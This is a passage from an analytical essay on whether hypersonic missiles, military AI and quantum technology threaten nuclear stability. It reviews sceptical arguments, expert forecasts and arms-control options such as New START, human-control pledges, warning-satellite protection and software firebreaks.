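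Three cases are too few to reveal a small risk. If each had a 20 per cent chance of leading to nuclear use, all three would still end safely about half the time. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the risk was below 1 per cent, researchers would need about 300 similar cases without nuclear use. Russia has fired far more than 300 nuclear-capable missiles at Ukraine, which suggests that ambiguity about a warhead is rarely enough to cause nuclear use. These launches are much weaker evidence about the risk of jamming a nuclear power's warning satellites, which nobody is known to have done during a war between two nuclear powers.

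Restraint could also encourage riskier attacks. Acton thought in 2018 that Russia or China might not believe an American threat to answer attacks on warning systems with nuclear weapons, because such a response would be so disproportionate. Each strike that draws no nuclear response gives the next attacker more reason to think such threats are empty, and an attacker may eventually dismiss a threat that is real.

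## Are these effects near, distant or overstated?

Countries with nuclear weapons have had their nuclear forces attacked without resorting to nuclear weapons, and the hypersonic missiles fired at Ukraine did less than Russian and American officials had predicted. The argument that these effects are overstated is strongest for hypersonic weapons, which add little to the threat from ballistic missiles, and for codebreaking quantum computers, which nobody has built. The argument is weakest for AI, because software can improve within months and run on sensors, drones and networks that armed forces already own. Even a distant capability can cause trouble now if a rival believes in it.

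### How use makes a weapon ordinary

Tracy offers the most developed sceptical theory, which he calls "normalization through use". People judge a new weapon by promises and fears until an army uses it in combat. Officials and analysts then compare the results with their expectations and begin to describe the weapon as a version of something familiar. According to the theory, combat use reduces the mystique of weapons that disappoint and increases respect for those that people had dismissed as primitive.

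The idea comes from sociologists who study civilian technology. Spectators laughed at the air-filled bicycle tyre when it first appeared on a racing track, but soon no serious racer used anything else. Poison gas is the closest military precedent. Before the First World War, people imagined it as a weapon that nobody could defend against. During the war, soldiers learned to protect themselves with masks, or even urine-soaked rags, and by the end armies generally thought gas was not very different from high explosive.

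Tracy tested the theory on four Russian long-range weapons that first saw combat in Ukraine. He chose a class of weapon rather than the most hyped examples to avoid finding only disappointments. For each weapon, he compared what officials, scholars and experts quoted in the press said before its use with how it performed and what they said afterwards.

Expectations were highest for the Kinzhal and Tsirkon missiles. Within days of the first Kinzhal strikes, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, said he "would not see it as a game changer". After Ukraine began shooting Kinzhals down, many commentators decided that they were not truly hypersonic and that Tsirkon would be the real test. They lost faith in Tsirkon too once Ukraine reported intercepting it. Few people had expected Oreshnik. Ukrainian officials first took it for an intercontinental missile, but Western officials and analysts soon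 played down its importance.

The fourth weapon, the UMPK, did much better than expected. This cheap kit turns old Russian bombs into glide bombs with a range of about 70 km. When Russia began using it in early 2023, some analysts took this as a sign of desperation. But Ukraine then had little success in stopping the bombs, Russia ordered more than 70,000 kits for 2025, and NATO held a contest to find countermeasures.

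Tracy's evidence is mostly what people say about weapons, which can differ from how much the weapons matter. Analysts may now call glide bombs ordinary, but some also credit them with driving Russian advances. NATO had an obvious reason to reassure the public about Oreshnik, whatever its planners thought. All four weapons come from one country and one war. The study leaves out small drones because they carry much smaller explosives, although they have probably changed the fighting more than any of the four. Tracy cites a 2022 study that found little evidence of a drone revolution, but it predates the mass use of small drones in Ukraine.

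The theory also depends on the weapon being used in war. Tracy accepts that nuclear weapons remained exceptional after 1945, and that a weapon can come to seem strange again if nobody uses it for a long time. A nuclear-armed glider, a secret jamming technique or software for tracking missile launchers might not be used in war before the crisis in which it matters most. If so, experience could correct exaggerated fears of these weapons only after that crisis.

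### Why institutions exaggerate

People who develop weapons have a reason to promise too much because they need money and attention. Tracy includes scholars in this criticism, because weapons programmes often fund their research and seek their support. A weapon may spend decades in development and only a short time in war, so claims about it go untested for most of its life. Texas National Security Review's *Beyond the Hype*, a summary of an interview with Tracy, adds that forecasters give too much weight to extreme scenarios and face little accountability. Tracy also cites Herbert Lin's point, from the same roundtable, that new military technology often disappoints its users.

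Rivals can both benefit from exaggeration. Krause, Peh and Warren, in *Strategic Stability and Emerging Russian and Chinese Technologies*, describe Russia's new nuclear weapons partly as status symbols for a leadership that can compete with the United States and China in few other fields. Putin's boasts probably also helped Americans seeking money for their own hypersonic weapons.

Many earlier predictions about technology and security have failed. In 2015 the political scientists Matthew Kroenig and Tristan Volpe warned that 3-D printing could lead to "a cascade of nuclear weapons proliferation", which has not happened. In the 1980s the United States planned to stop Soviet missiles with lasers and other directed-energy weapons. Four decades later, a laser that can stop an intercontinental missile is still speculative.

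But a list of failures is a biased sample. A 2018 review of forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 found them fairly accurate overall, though more so for technologies with physical effects than for those that gather and process information. Experts have also missed important changes, including the spread of small drones. The record gives good reason to doubt a dramatic claim about a particular weapon, but not to expect few surprises.

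### What the new weapons add to old ones

Krause and colleagues ask whether each technology changes a country's real or perceived advantages, adds uncertainty, or makes it harder for governments to communicate. They find that Russia's hypersonic weapons barely change the nuclear balance. Avangard could hit American missile silos, but older Russian missiles could do that just as well. AI might even help stability if it improved Russian air defences enough to make Russia's nuclear forces less vulnerable.

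They worry more about an anti-satellite weapon that Russia is reportedly developing. It might reach the high orbit used by important American nuclear command satellites. A non-nuclear version could be more dangerous than a nuclear one, because it could destroy American satellites while sparing Russia's own.

They are more concerned about China than about Russia. Chinese gliders are poor weapons for destroying American nuclear forces, but they could weaken the defence of American bases and allies in the Pacific. A system that travels partly in orbit could also approach from directions American radars do not cover. Their most worrying quantum scenario is less convincing because it assumes that a quantum computer would let AI absorb training data much faster. Loading large amounts of data is one of the things quantum computers do worst.

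Ellison and colleagues call the debate about new technology and nuclear weapons "alarmist and unspecific". They complain that visions of machines launching missiles on their own distract from more plausible dangers. Yet they expect new technologies to damage strategic stability in the coming years. They are reluctant to estimate the risk because nobody knows how the technologies will develop, how governments will use them or how rivals will interpret that use.

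Other sceptics think politics matters more than technology. Caitlin Talmadge, whose work Krause and colleagues cite, argues that new technology is only sometimes necessary for a war to escalate and rarely sufficient. Kroenig argues in *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?* (2021) that a technology's effect depends on who has it. He thinks an advantage for Russia or China would be dangerous because they want to change the international order, while an American advantage would help to preserve it.

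Kroenig is right that the same missile can be more or less dangerous depending on its owner's aims. But Chinese leaders would hardly agree that American superiority is stabilising, and their response depends on their own view. His argument also does little to address false alarms, which can mislead even a government content with the existing order.

### A forecast from 2021

The most systematic forecast is *Negative Multiplicity* (Favaro, Renic and Kühn 2022), from a peace research institute at the University of Hamburg. It draws on a survey of 30 experts about 12 technologies in the United States, Russia and China. Each expert assessed at least five technologies, rating their maturity in 2021, 2030 and 2040 on a nine-point scale from basic research to proven use. The experts also scored, from zero to five, how much each technology could strengthen or weaken arms-race stability, crisis stability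 and humanitarian principles.

The experts expected six of the 12 technologies to be usable on the battlefield by 2030 and all of them by 2040. They expected hypersonic weapons, directed-energy weapons and military quantum technology to mature especially quickly before 2030. The table compares some of their judgments with the situation in late 2026.

| Technology | Arms-race stability | Crisis stability | Position in late 2026 |
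|---|---|---|---|
| Hypersonic weapons | Weaken | Weaken | Fielded by all three countries |
| Directed-energy weapons | Weaken | Weaken | Short-range lasers in limited use against drones |
| AI for cyber operations | Weaken | Weaken | AI took over a well-secured test network without help |
| AI for command and surveillance | Strengthen | Strengthen | In use, with at least one serious error |
| Quantum technology for codebreaking and encryption | Weaken | Strengthen | Quantum-resistant encryption in use; no known codebreaking machine |
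| Quantum technology for command and sensing | Weaken | Strengthen | Navigation trials; no proven gain in data analysis |

The hypersonic forecast has held up well so far. The United States had no operational hypersonic weapon in late October 2026, but a month later Lieutenant General Frank Lozano said that the first Dark Eagle battery was "fully fielded" and "ready to go", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). *Air Force launches next phase of hypersonic missile program* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Air Force's ARRW missile has also moved into production. One battery and one production contract do not amount to a large force, but the United States has met the forecast years early. Russia was easier to forecast because it had fielded Kinzhal in 2017 and Avangard in 2019, before the survey.

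The AI forecast shows that the maturity scale cannot record even large gains in capability after a technology reaches the top. The experts already considered AI for cyber operations close to deployment in 2021, and they agreed completely on how mature it would be in 2030. But in a 2026 test, the best models took over a well-defended network on their own, which the AI tools of 2021 could not do.

The forecasts about stability are much harder to check. Experts hoped that AI for command and surveillance would give leaders a clearer picture in a crisis. The false report about a Chinese ship is evidence against that, but any cases where AI prevented a mistake would probably go unreported.

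Favaro and colleagues found the experts through their own professional networks, and all the experts came from Western Europe and North America. Favaro and colleagues acknowledge that many of the effects the experts considered stabilising were simply gains for the United States and its allies, which is the same problem as in Kroenig's argument. They also suspect that mentioning 2040 in the questions may have encouraged experts to choose that year as the date when all the technologies would be ready.

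The wording of the questions probably affected the scores too. Many questions were about how far a technology *could* have an effect, so a high score may reflect a frightening possibility rather than a likely one. Some, such as whether a technology could enable a disarming first strike, had no matching question about a positive effect. The survey also had no separate category for electronic warfare, which has since provided some of the clearest evidence of AI's military value.

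### Does fast AI progress shorten the timelines?

The first argument against the sceptics is the speed of AI progress. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture that Paul Erdős posed in 1946, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). AI is also doing more of the work of improving AI. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. If AI can do that much research, past weapons programmes may be a poor guide to how soon new capabilities will arrive.

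Some sceptical evidence is already out of date. Tracy cites a 2024 judgment that AI is at best a "narrow intelligence" with encyclopaedic knowledge, unsuited to military command. Systems that prove new theorems are hard to describe that way, though skill in mathematics does not show that a system can command an army. Favaro and colleagues cite research finding that experts have generally forecast AI poorly. This is a reason to distrust both long timelines and confident predictions of imminent breakthroughs.

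Faster research shortens a weapons programme only to the extent that research is what takes the time. If a programme takes T years, and AI makes a share a of the work s times faster, the new length is

T × (1 − a + a/s).

Suppose a missile takes ten years to develop, and design and software take up 30 per cent of that time. If AI makes this part ten times faster, the programme still takes 7.3 years. Even if design and software took no time at all, it would take seven years. Now suppose a two-year project to improve image recognition on existing satellites is 90 per cent software work. The same tenfold speed-up cuts it to less than five months.

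Most of the remaining time in a missile programme goes on physical work. ARRW took eight years to get from its first development contract to production, and engineers had to build and fly missiles to find out whether the design worked. AI could improve designs so that fewer tests fail, and it may speed up factories. But someone still has to make the parts, launch the satellites and produce enough interceptors.

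Training data also remain scarce. A more capable model may learn from fewer examples, and it can generate possible ways an opponent might hide its missiles in wartime, but it cannot determine which is right by reasoning alone.

Armed forces also have to adopt the technology. Krause and colleagues describe China's difficulties in doing so, drawing on a June 2024 study in which the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research centre, examined Chinese military writings. Chinese experts complained of inadequate testing standards, poor data and incompatible equipment. Supply problems held back sensors, and some senior officers did not trust AI whose decisions nobody could explain. China's military had been more successful with routine tasks such as predicting when equipment would need maintenance.

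That picture is more than two years old, and Senator Rounds's remark about China's targeting networks suggests faster progress since. Chinese commanders may also have exaggerated their difficulties to get more money, just as weapons developers exaggerate their successes. But a better AI model does not by itself provide sensors or make old radios compatible. It may help with testing and trust, but officers have good reason to want evidence before relying on it in war.

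The sceptics' timelines are probably too long for hacking, signal recognition, image analysis and staff work, because new software for these tasks can run on existing equipment. They are more reasonable for interceptors, satellite networks and quantum computers. AI could still shorten the timeline for quantum computing by finding an algorithm that needs a much smaller machine, but someone would have to build that machine.

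### Are combinations worse than their parts?

Favaro and colleagues use the term "negative multiplicity" for the mostly harmful effects of several technologies arriving together. They used a clustering algorithm to group technologies with similar scores. The most worrying group contained hypersonic weapons, directed-energy weapons, anti-satellite weapons and AI for information warfare, which have little in common technically.

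That result does not show that combinations are worse than the sum of their parts, because the experts scored each technology separately. The algorithm could find technologies with similar effects but could not measure how they interact. It also sorted only 12 technologies using 48 scores for each, which makes chance patterns more likely, although the researchers tested the groups statistically. They recommend studying combinations through scenarios and exercises.

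Combined technologies could multiply each other's effects when they improve different steps of the same attack. If an attack on a mobile launcher requires finding, tracking and hitting it, and each step has a 50 per cent chance of success, the whole attack works 12.5 per cent of the time. Raising any one step to 90 per cent increases this to 22.5 per cent, a gain of 10 percentage points. Raising all three increases it to 73 per cent, a gain of about 60 points, twice the sum of the three separate gains.

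One weak step can cancel most of the benefit of combining technologies. If an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding a target, a 90 per cent chance of then tracking it and only a 10 per cent chance of then hitting it, the attack works about 8 per cent of the time. When technologies do the same job, their combined effect is also less than the sum of their separate effects. Two independent ways of blinding a radar, each with a 50 per cent chance of working, together give a 75 per cent chance. Defenders can combine technologies too, for example by using AI to coordinate decoys and jamming.

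The combinations that would most threaten nuclear forces have the least public evidence behind them.

| Combination | Best public evidence | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|
| AI guidance and electronic warfare | Drones that finish an attack after jamming cuts their radio link | Used in war |
| Quantum sensors and software that removes noise | Aircraft navigation by magnetic field | Flight trials |
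| AI and quantum error correction | Learned decoders for quantum processors | Laboratory tests |
| AI and hypersonic flight or interception | Learned steering and control programs | Mostly simulation |
| AI surveillance and fast strikes on many mobile launchers | Separate demonstrations of some parts | Whole system unproven |
| Quantum codebreaking and attacks on nuclear command | Designs for future computers | On paper |

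Combining two of these technologies can matter even when neither is advanced. In drones, a modest image-matching program is valuable because jamming has made radio control unreliable. Russia may also have more advanced combinations. Krause and colleagues say it has had some success with electronic warfare systems that use AI, and warn that these could help it target satellites. But the best-documented changes in Russia's electronic warfare in Ukraine did not depend on AI.

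Secret programmes could be further along than the table suggests, but they would still have to make every step work together. For strikes on mobile launchers, that means a large exercise with satellites, communications and missiles. A rival might detect parts of such an exercise but not be able to tell how well it went.

### When belief is enough

In the simple model of striking first, leaders act on the losses they expect. In the earlier example, technology that cut a first striker's losses from 90 to 40 was enough to make a leader attack. A leader who wrongly believed the technology worked would also attack, but would suffer losses of 90.

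Some evidence suggests that this kind of overconfidence affects real decisions. Marina Favaro and Heather Williams, in work cited by Tracy and by Krause and colleagues, argue that Russia's belief in its technological superiority contributed to the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. This belief was probably not the main cause. Russia also misjudged Ukrainian politics and resistance, and there is no way to test whether it would have invaded without the new missiles.

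Wargames allow a more direct comparison. Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer gave some teams the means to hack an opponent's nuclear command system and told some that their own system was vulnerable. According to Krause and colleagues' summary, players became overconfident in their cyber weapons, and some thought using them would make up for weaknesses in their own defences. Some vulnerable teams were willing to rely on automation and "dead hand orders" to strengthen deterrence. Players do not face real deaths, so the results are better evidence of how people reason than of how often leaders would take such risks.

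Krause and colleagues suggest that if China thinks it is behind in AI, it might become more cautious, or it might take greater risks because it fears for its nuclear forces. They do not think anyone can predict which is more likely. A country that feels vulnerable in peacetime also has slower options than attacking, such as building more missiles, so false beliefs about a rival's capability are more likely to cause an arms race than a sudden war.

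In the late 1950s many Americans believed there was a "missile gap", with the Soviet Union holding far more long-range missiles than the United States. By September 1961 satellite photographs had helped show that the Soviet Union had only a few. The United States still went on to build a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles, though the false belief was not the only reason.

A similar mistake about AI could last longer, because satellites can count missile silos but can't show whether a country has software that can find hidden launchers. A government without such software would struggle to prove that it had none, and a government with it would have good reason to keep it secret.

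## What agreements and technical measures could limit the risks?

No treaty now limits how many strategic nuclear weapons the United States, Russia and China can deploy, and none has ever limited military AI. The United States and China have promised in writing to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither can check the other's software. The measures most likely to work soon are those that would help a country even if its rivals cheated.

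### What ended with New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, counting every heavy bomber as one warhead, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, Russia offered to observe its main limits for another year, without verification. President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. But the United States never replied to the offer and wants a new treaty instead, Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* mentions reports that the two countries will keep talking, but predicts that both will deploy more weapons anyway.

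Avangard was the only hypersonic weapon in service that New START counted. Russia mounts it on modified SS-19 missiles, which the treaty already covered, and showed the glider to American inspectors in 2019. *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* (Rakotoarimanga, 2026) states that weapons that spend more than half their flight off a ballistic path largely fell outside the treaty. The treaty never limited Kinzhal or Tsirkon, and China never joined it. *Lamentations for the New START Treaty are immaterial*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, notes that the treaty also left out Oreshnik and Russia's Tu-22M3 bombers.

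New START's inspections were probably a bigger loss than its limits. Satellites can count silos, but they can't show how many warheads each missile carries. Under the treaty, inspectors could choose a missile at short notice and count its warheads, up to ten times a year. If a country secretly put extra warheads on 20 of its 400 missiles, ten random inspections would have about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one of them, rising to nearly 80 per cent over three years.

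Most of this had ended in practice before the treaty expired. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

A few older agreements remain, but none of them limits gliders, jamming or AI. A 1988 agreement requires the United States and Russia to notify each other at least a day before they launch a long-range ballistic missile. A 1971 agreement requires them to notify each other of signs of interference with their warning systems that could risk nuclear war. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which also binds China, bans nuclear weapons in orbit.

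### What governments have promised about human control

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". France and Britain have made a broader promise covering "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The difference matters because software can mislead a president long before the final order. A government could let AI write the list of options and still keep the American-Chinese promise, but that would be harder to reconcile with the French and British one.

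The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes both promises. In it, the Assembly demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which these systems will not initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons on their own. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico proposed the resolution, and the Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions.

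No nuclear-armed state voted for the General Assembly resolution on human control of nuclear weapons, according to *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026). General Assembly resolutions are not legally binding. The vote is weak evidence that these states want machines to make nuclear decisions, since France and Britain had already promised human control. They may have been unwilling to endorse the resolution's preamble, which describes the total elimination of nuclear weapons as the only absolute guarantee against their use.

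A separate resolution on military AI in general had much wider support, with 167 votes to five, according to the United Nations. The United States and Russia were among the five countries that voted against it. The resolution led to a three-day exchange in Geneva in June 2026, the first UN meeting of its kind, as Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. In November, countries at talks on autonomous weapons set a goal of developing rules by 2028, but Russian opposition weakened the outcome, according to AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

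The United States and China have moved further in direct talks. In May 2026 they agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, and in September, during Xi's visit to Washington, they added a communication channel for AI incidents. Both governments put this in writing, in almost the same words. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese version, and Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American one, which uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Neither version mentions nuclear weapons or defines an incident. The two militaries had not yet concluded a memorandum on crisis communication, but agreed to do so "as soon as possible".

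It is less clear what Xi and Trump agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's written account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control. It presents this as Xi's own view, not a joint commitment, and mentions neither military AI nor nuclear weapons. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how that would work.

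| Date | Commitment | Form |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US and China: human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Written |
| December 2025 | UN: human control and oversight of nuclear command systems | Non-binding resolution |
| September 2026 | US and China: AI dialogue and incident channel | Written |
| November 2026 | US and China: humans involved in all military decisions that use AI | Bessent's spoken account |

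Bessent's version would be the broadest of the American-Chinese promises because it also covers conventional forces, but it has the least backing. The word "involved" could describe an officer who approves every recommendation within seconds, and people were involved at every stage of the false report about the Chinese ship.

The incident channel could be more useful than another statement of principle. In a case like the ship's, American officials could have used it to ask Beijing about the cargo before sending anyone to board. This would have helped only if Beijing answered and the Americans believed the answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

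### Checking software

An operator can replace a program in minutes before an inspection and restore it afterward, whereas a missile is hard to hide at short notice. Rakotoarimanga notes that updates can change what a command system does without visibly changing the hardware, and that operators can configure the same system to serve conventional or nuclear forces.

A rival that was shown the software could look for weaknesses in it or learn which signals would fool it. Reading the code of a neural network also reveals little about its behaviour, because that depends on millions or billions of numbers that engineers did not choose individually.

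Cryptography can solve a small part of the problem of verifying limits on military AI. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, commonly 256 bits long, and changing a single character of the file produces a completely different one. A country could give its rival the fingerprint of an approved program and later show that a copy still matched, without revealing the program before then. But inspectors would also need to know that the command centre was running that copy and had no other program connected to it. Even then, a match would show only that the program was unchanged, and it could have been dangerous from the start.

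Governments can more realistically check the things around the software:

| What to check | How | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments | Count launchers, radars and satellites | The same hardware may run different software |
| Tests | Watch launches and share flight data | Simulations leave no trace |
| Procedures | Observe exercises and compare written rules | Crews may act differently in a crisis |
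| Notifications | Compare announcements with what sensors detect | A government may stay silent about a secret test |

An American observer could, for example, watch Chinese officers respond to a simulated alarm and see whether they wait for a second kind of sensor to confirm it. This would provide some evidence about their training but would not show whether the system has a hidden automatic mode. Notifications are easier, but they need a reliable way to reach the people who must act on them. The 1995 false alarm over a Norwegian rocket happened because a notice failed to reach a radar crew.

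### Limits on hypersonic weapons

A ban on hypersonic flight tests, which the physicist Mark Gubrud has long supported, would be fairly easy to monitor because infrared satellites detect the launches and developers cannot trust a new glider that has never flown. Other researchers would limit where countries deploy the weapons or try to stop them spreading beyond the United States, Russia and China. Ellison and colleagues propose, more modestly, that governments be open about what their programmes are for, so that rivals do not mistake them for preparations for a first strike. They also want Europe to keep talking to China directly instead of leaving the subject to Washington.

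*Technology Acquisition and Arms Control*, an essay in the *Texas National Security Review*, objects that advocates of limits on hypersonic weapons have not worked out which feature of the weapons is dangerous. Some features may be stabilising. A ban on all hypersonic gliders would deprive Russia and China of one way to get a retaliatory strike past missile defences, and they would probably demand limits on those defences in return. The ban would also not cover fast ballistic missiles, which can do much of the same damage.

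The best response is to agree on a minimum flight time for all types of missile by keeping launchers beyond a set distance. A missile averaging 3 km per second takes about 19 minutes to fly 3,500 km. In the earlier timeline, that would leave a leader about six minutes to decide, compared with none for a launch from 1,500 km. States could use satellites to look for large land-based launchers inside the agreed distance, though small mobile ones would be harder to find.

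China would have to give up much more than the United States under such a rule. In 2017 the American commander in the Pacific estimated that over 90 per cent of China's land-based missiles would have violated the 1987 treaty on ground-launched missiles if China had been a party. American submarines and aircraft could still approach China. China therefore has little reason to accept unless the United States also offers limits on those, or on missile defence.

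Many Americans would object that a test ban now would lock in a Russian and Chinese lead. The *Texas National Security Review* essay suggests that such a lead matters less than it seems, because hypersonic weapons give few benefits to a country that is already dominant. It cites an estimate of $106 million for each of the US Army's hypersonic missiles, against a little over $1 million for a cruise missile. The essay also predicted that Kinzhal and Tsirkon would get past Patriot, but Ukraine has since shot down both. If anything, these interceptions strengthen the essay's case that the United States can wait, though White's argument about striking mobile launchers quickly still holds.

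### Leaving warning satellites alone

A promise not to attack or jam warning satellites would help prevent a conventional war from looking like the start of a nuclear one. Ellison and colleagues recommend cooperation on space security, and Acton has proposed that countries keep their spacecraft out of zones around each other's high-altitude satellites. New START protected the satellites each side relied on to check compliance, but that protection expired with the treaty.

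Countries can monitor such zones with telescopes and radars. A spacecraft closing at 100 metres per second takes 83 minutes to cover 500 km but only about eight minutes to cover 50 km. A wide zone would therefore give officers time to ask what the spacecraft was doing before it arrived. The zone would not protect satellites from a laser or jammer on the ground, and the owner of a failing satellite might still not know whether someone had attacked it.

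The main objection is that American warning satellites also help shoot down conventional missiles. In a war over Taiwan, a ban would protect an American military advantage just when China most wanted to remove it. China might accept the ban in peacetime and break it within hours of a war starting.

China, however, is building its own warning satellites and will have more to lose from attacks on them as it comes to rely on launch on warning. That gives the ban a better chance than it had ten years ago. The United States could make the ban more attractive by moving some conventional missions to separate satellites, but this would cost money, and an opponent would have to believe that the nuclear satellites no longer supported non-nuclear missions.

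### Automatic stops

Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, wants nuclear-armed states to discuss automated "firebreaks" to block AI actions that lead to nuclear escalation. He also wants them to commit formally, ideally in a binding agreement, to human control over nuclear use. Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts made a similar appeal from Rome in July 2026.

Engineers could build a simple firebreak by connecting the warning software to the launch network through hardware that carries data in only one direction. The software could receive reports but could not send an order, which a person would have to enter on separate equipment. Another firebreak could stop a program from raising the alert level if only one kind of sensor had detected an attack.

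Military commanders would worry that a stop could block a genuine order. If each of 400 missiles had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of wrongly rejecting an order, an average of only 0.4 missiles would fail to launch. But if one shared fault could disable every missile, an enemy would have a strong reason to look for it. This is a good reason to put firebreaks on the software that gives advice and keep them out of the path of human orders.

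Rivals probably couldn't verify these measures, but they wouldn't always need to, because a country benefits from preventing its own accidental launch whatever its opponents do. Firebreaks are less useful when a machine gives people false information, because a president who believes it will still follow all the correct steps.

### An end to launch on warning

Waiting for a nuclear explosion before retaliating would remove the danger of launching on a false alarm. Trinkunas and Lin think the United States could do this if it relied on submarines and aircraft. Kimball wants all the major nuclear powers to move away from prompt retaliation, and would pair this with a declaration that nuclear weapons exist only to deter nuclear attack.

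A country that waits before launching might lose its silo-based missiles without firing them. The United States could still retaliate from submarines. If eight were at sea, each with 20 missiles carrying four warheads, they would have 640 warheads. Russia keeps more of its force on land, and China has just built hundreds of silos, so both would risk more by waiting. An American promise to wait might be worthwhile even if Russia and China did not make the same promise, because it would reduce the risk of the United States launching by mistake.

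If the United States removed warheads from its missiles or blocked its silo doors, satellites or inspectors could verify the change, and reversing it would take hours or days. In a crisis, though, the United States and a rival might both rush to make their missiles ready again, and whichever finished first would have a temporary advantage. Changing only the orders avoids that race, but rivals could not see the change. It is still probably the safer option for a country with secure submarines, since the main purpose is to prevent that country's own mistakes.

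### Post-quantum upgrades

States can replace vulnerable encryption without an agreement, and the NSA has already set a deadline for new military equipment to use stronger encryption. This would make orders harder to forge and give leaders less reason to panic at a rumour that a rival had broken their codes.

The strongest objection is that a rushed change of encryption could cut off the networks that carry warnings and orders. Armed forces can reduce that risk by running old and new links side by side until they have tested the new ones. They could also tell rivals roughly when to expect large changes, because a mass change of keys could look as suspicious from outside as the Able Archer exercise did in 1983. Governments also need to upgrade the hotlines between them, since a forged message could do more harm than no message.

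Better encryption also makes spying harder, which can remove a source of reassurance. A government that can read some of its rival's messages may learn that an alarming troop movement is only an exercise. Losing that information matters, but governments have other sources, such as satellites, and no military is likely to leave its launch orders exposed to reassure a rival.

### If the other side cheats

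The American delegation at the UN warned against "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump rejected global regulation again in November. One argument for this position is that restraint benefits whichever country is least careful to keep its promises.

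How strong that argument is depends on what a country loses if it is cheated. Suppose mutual restraint is worth B, and secretly being cheated costs L. The rival cheats with probability c, and inspectors catch the cheating with probability d, in which case the agreement ends with no gain or loss. Signing is worthwhile when

(1 − c) × B > c × (1 − d) × L.

If B is 10, L is 90 and the rival has a 30 per cent chance of cheating, the left side is 7. Without inspections, the right side is 27, so the country should refuse the agreement. If inspectors catch 80 per cent of cheating, the right side falls to 5.4 and the agreement becomes barely worthwhile. For a firebreak or better encryption, L is close to zero because the country keeps most of the benefit even if its rival does nothing.

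The risk of undetected cheating is a strong argument against an unverified ban on software that finds mobile launchers, because a country that secretly kept such software might gain a large advantage and inspectors would have little chance of finding it. It is a much weaker argument against launch notifications, a working incident channel or an American decision to wait before retaliating. Limits on warheads fall in between, because inspectors can catch large violations and small ones matter little. The US government concluded that Russia may have slightly exceeded New START's warhead limit for parts of 2024, but a few extra warheads would not have let Russia destroy the American submarines at sea.

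China makes it harder to agree on a new warhead limit. The United States doesn't want to accept a limit with Russia while China's arsenal grows, and China has refused to negotiate limits while its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian arsenals. Rakotoarimanga considers a three-way verification system unachievable for now. A three-way agreement on launch notifications would require much less of China, which already exchanges such notifications with Russia and told the United States in advance about a long-range missile test over the Pacific in 2024.
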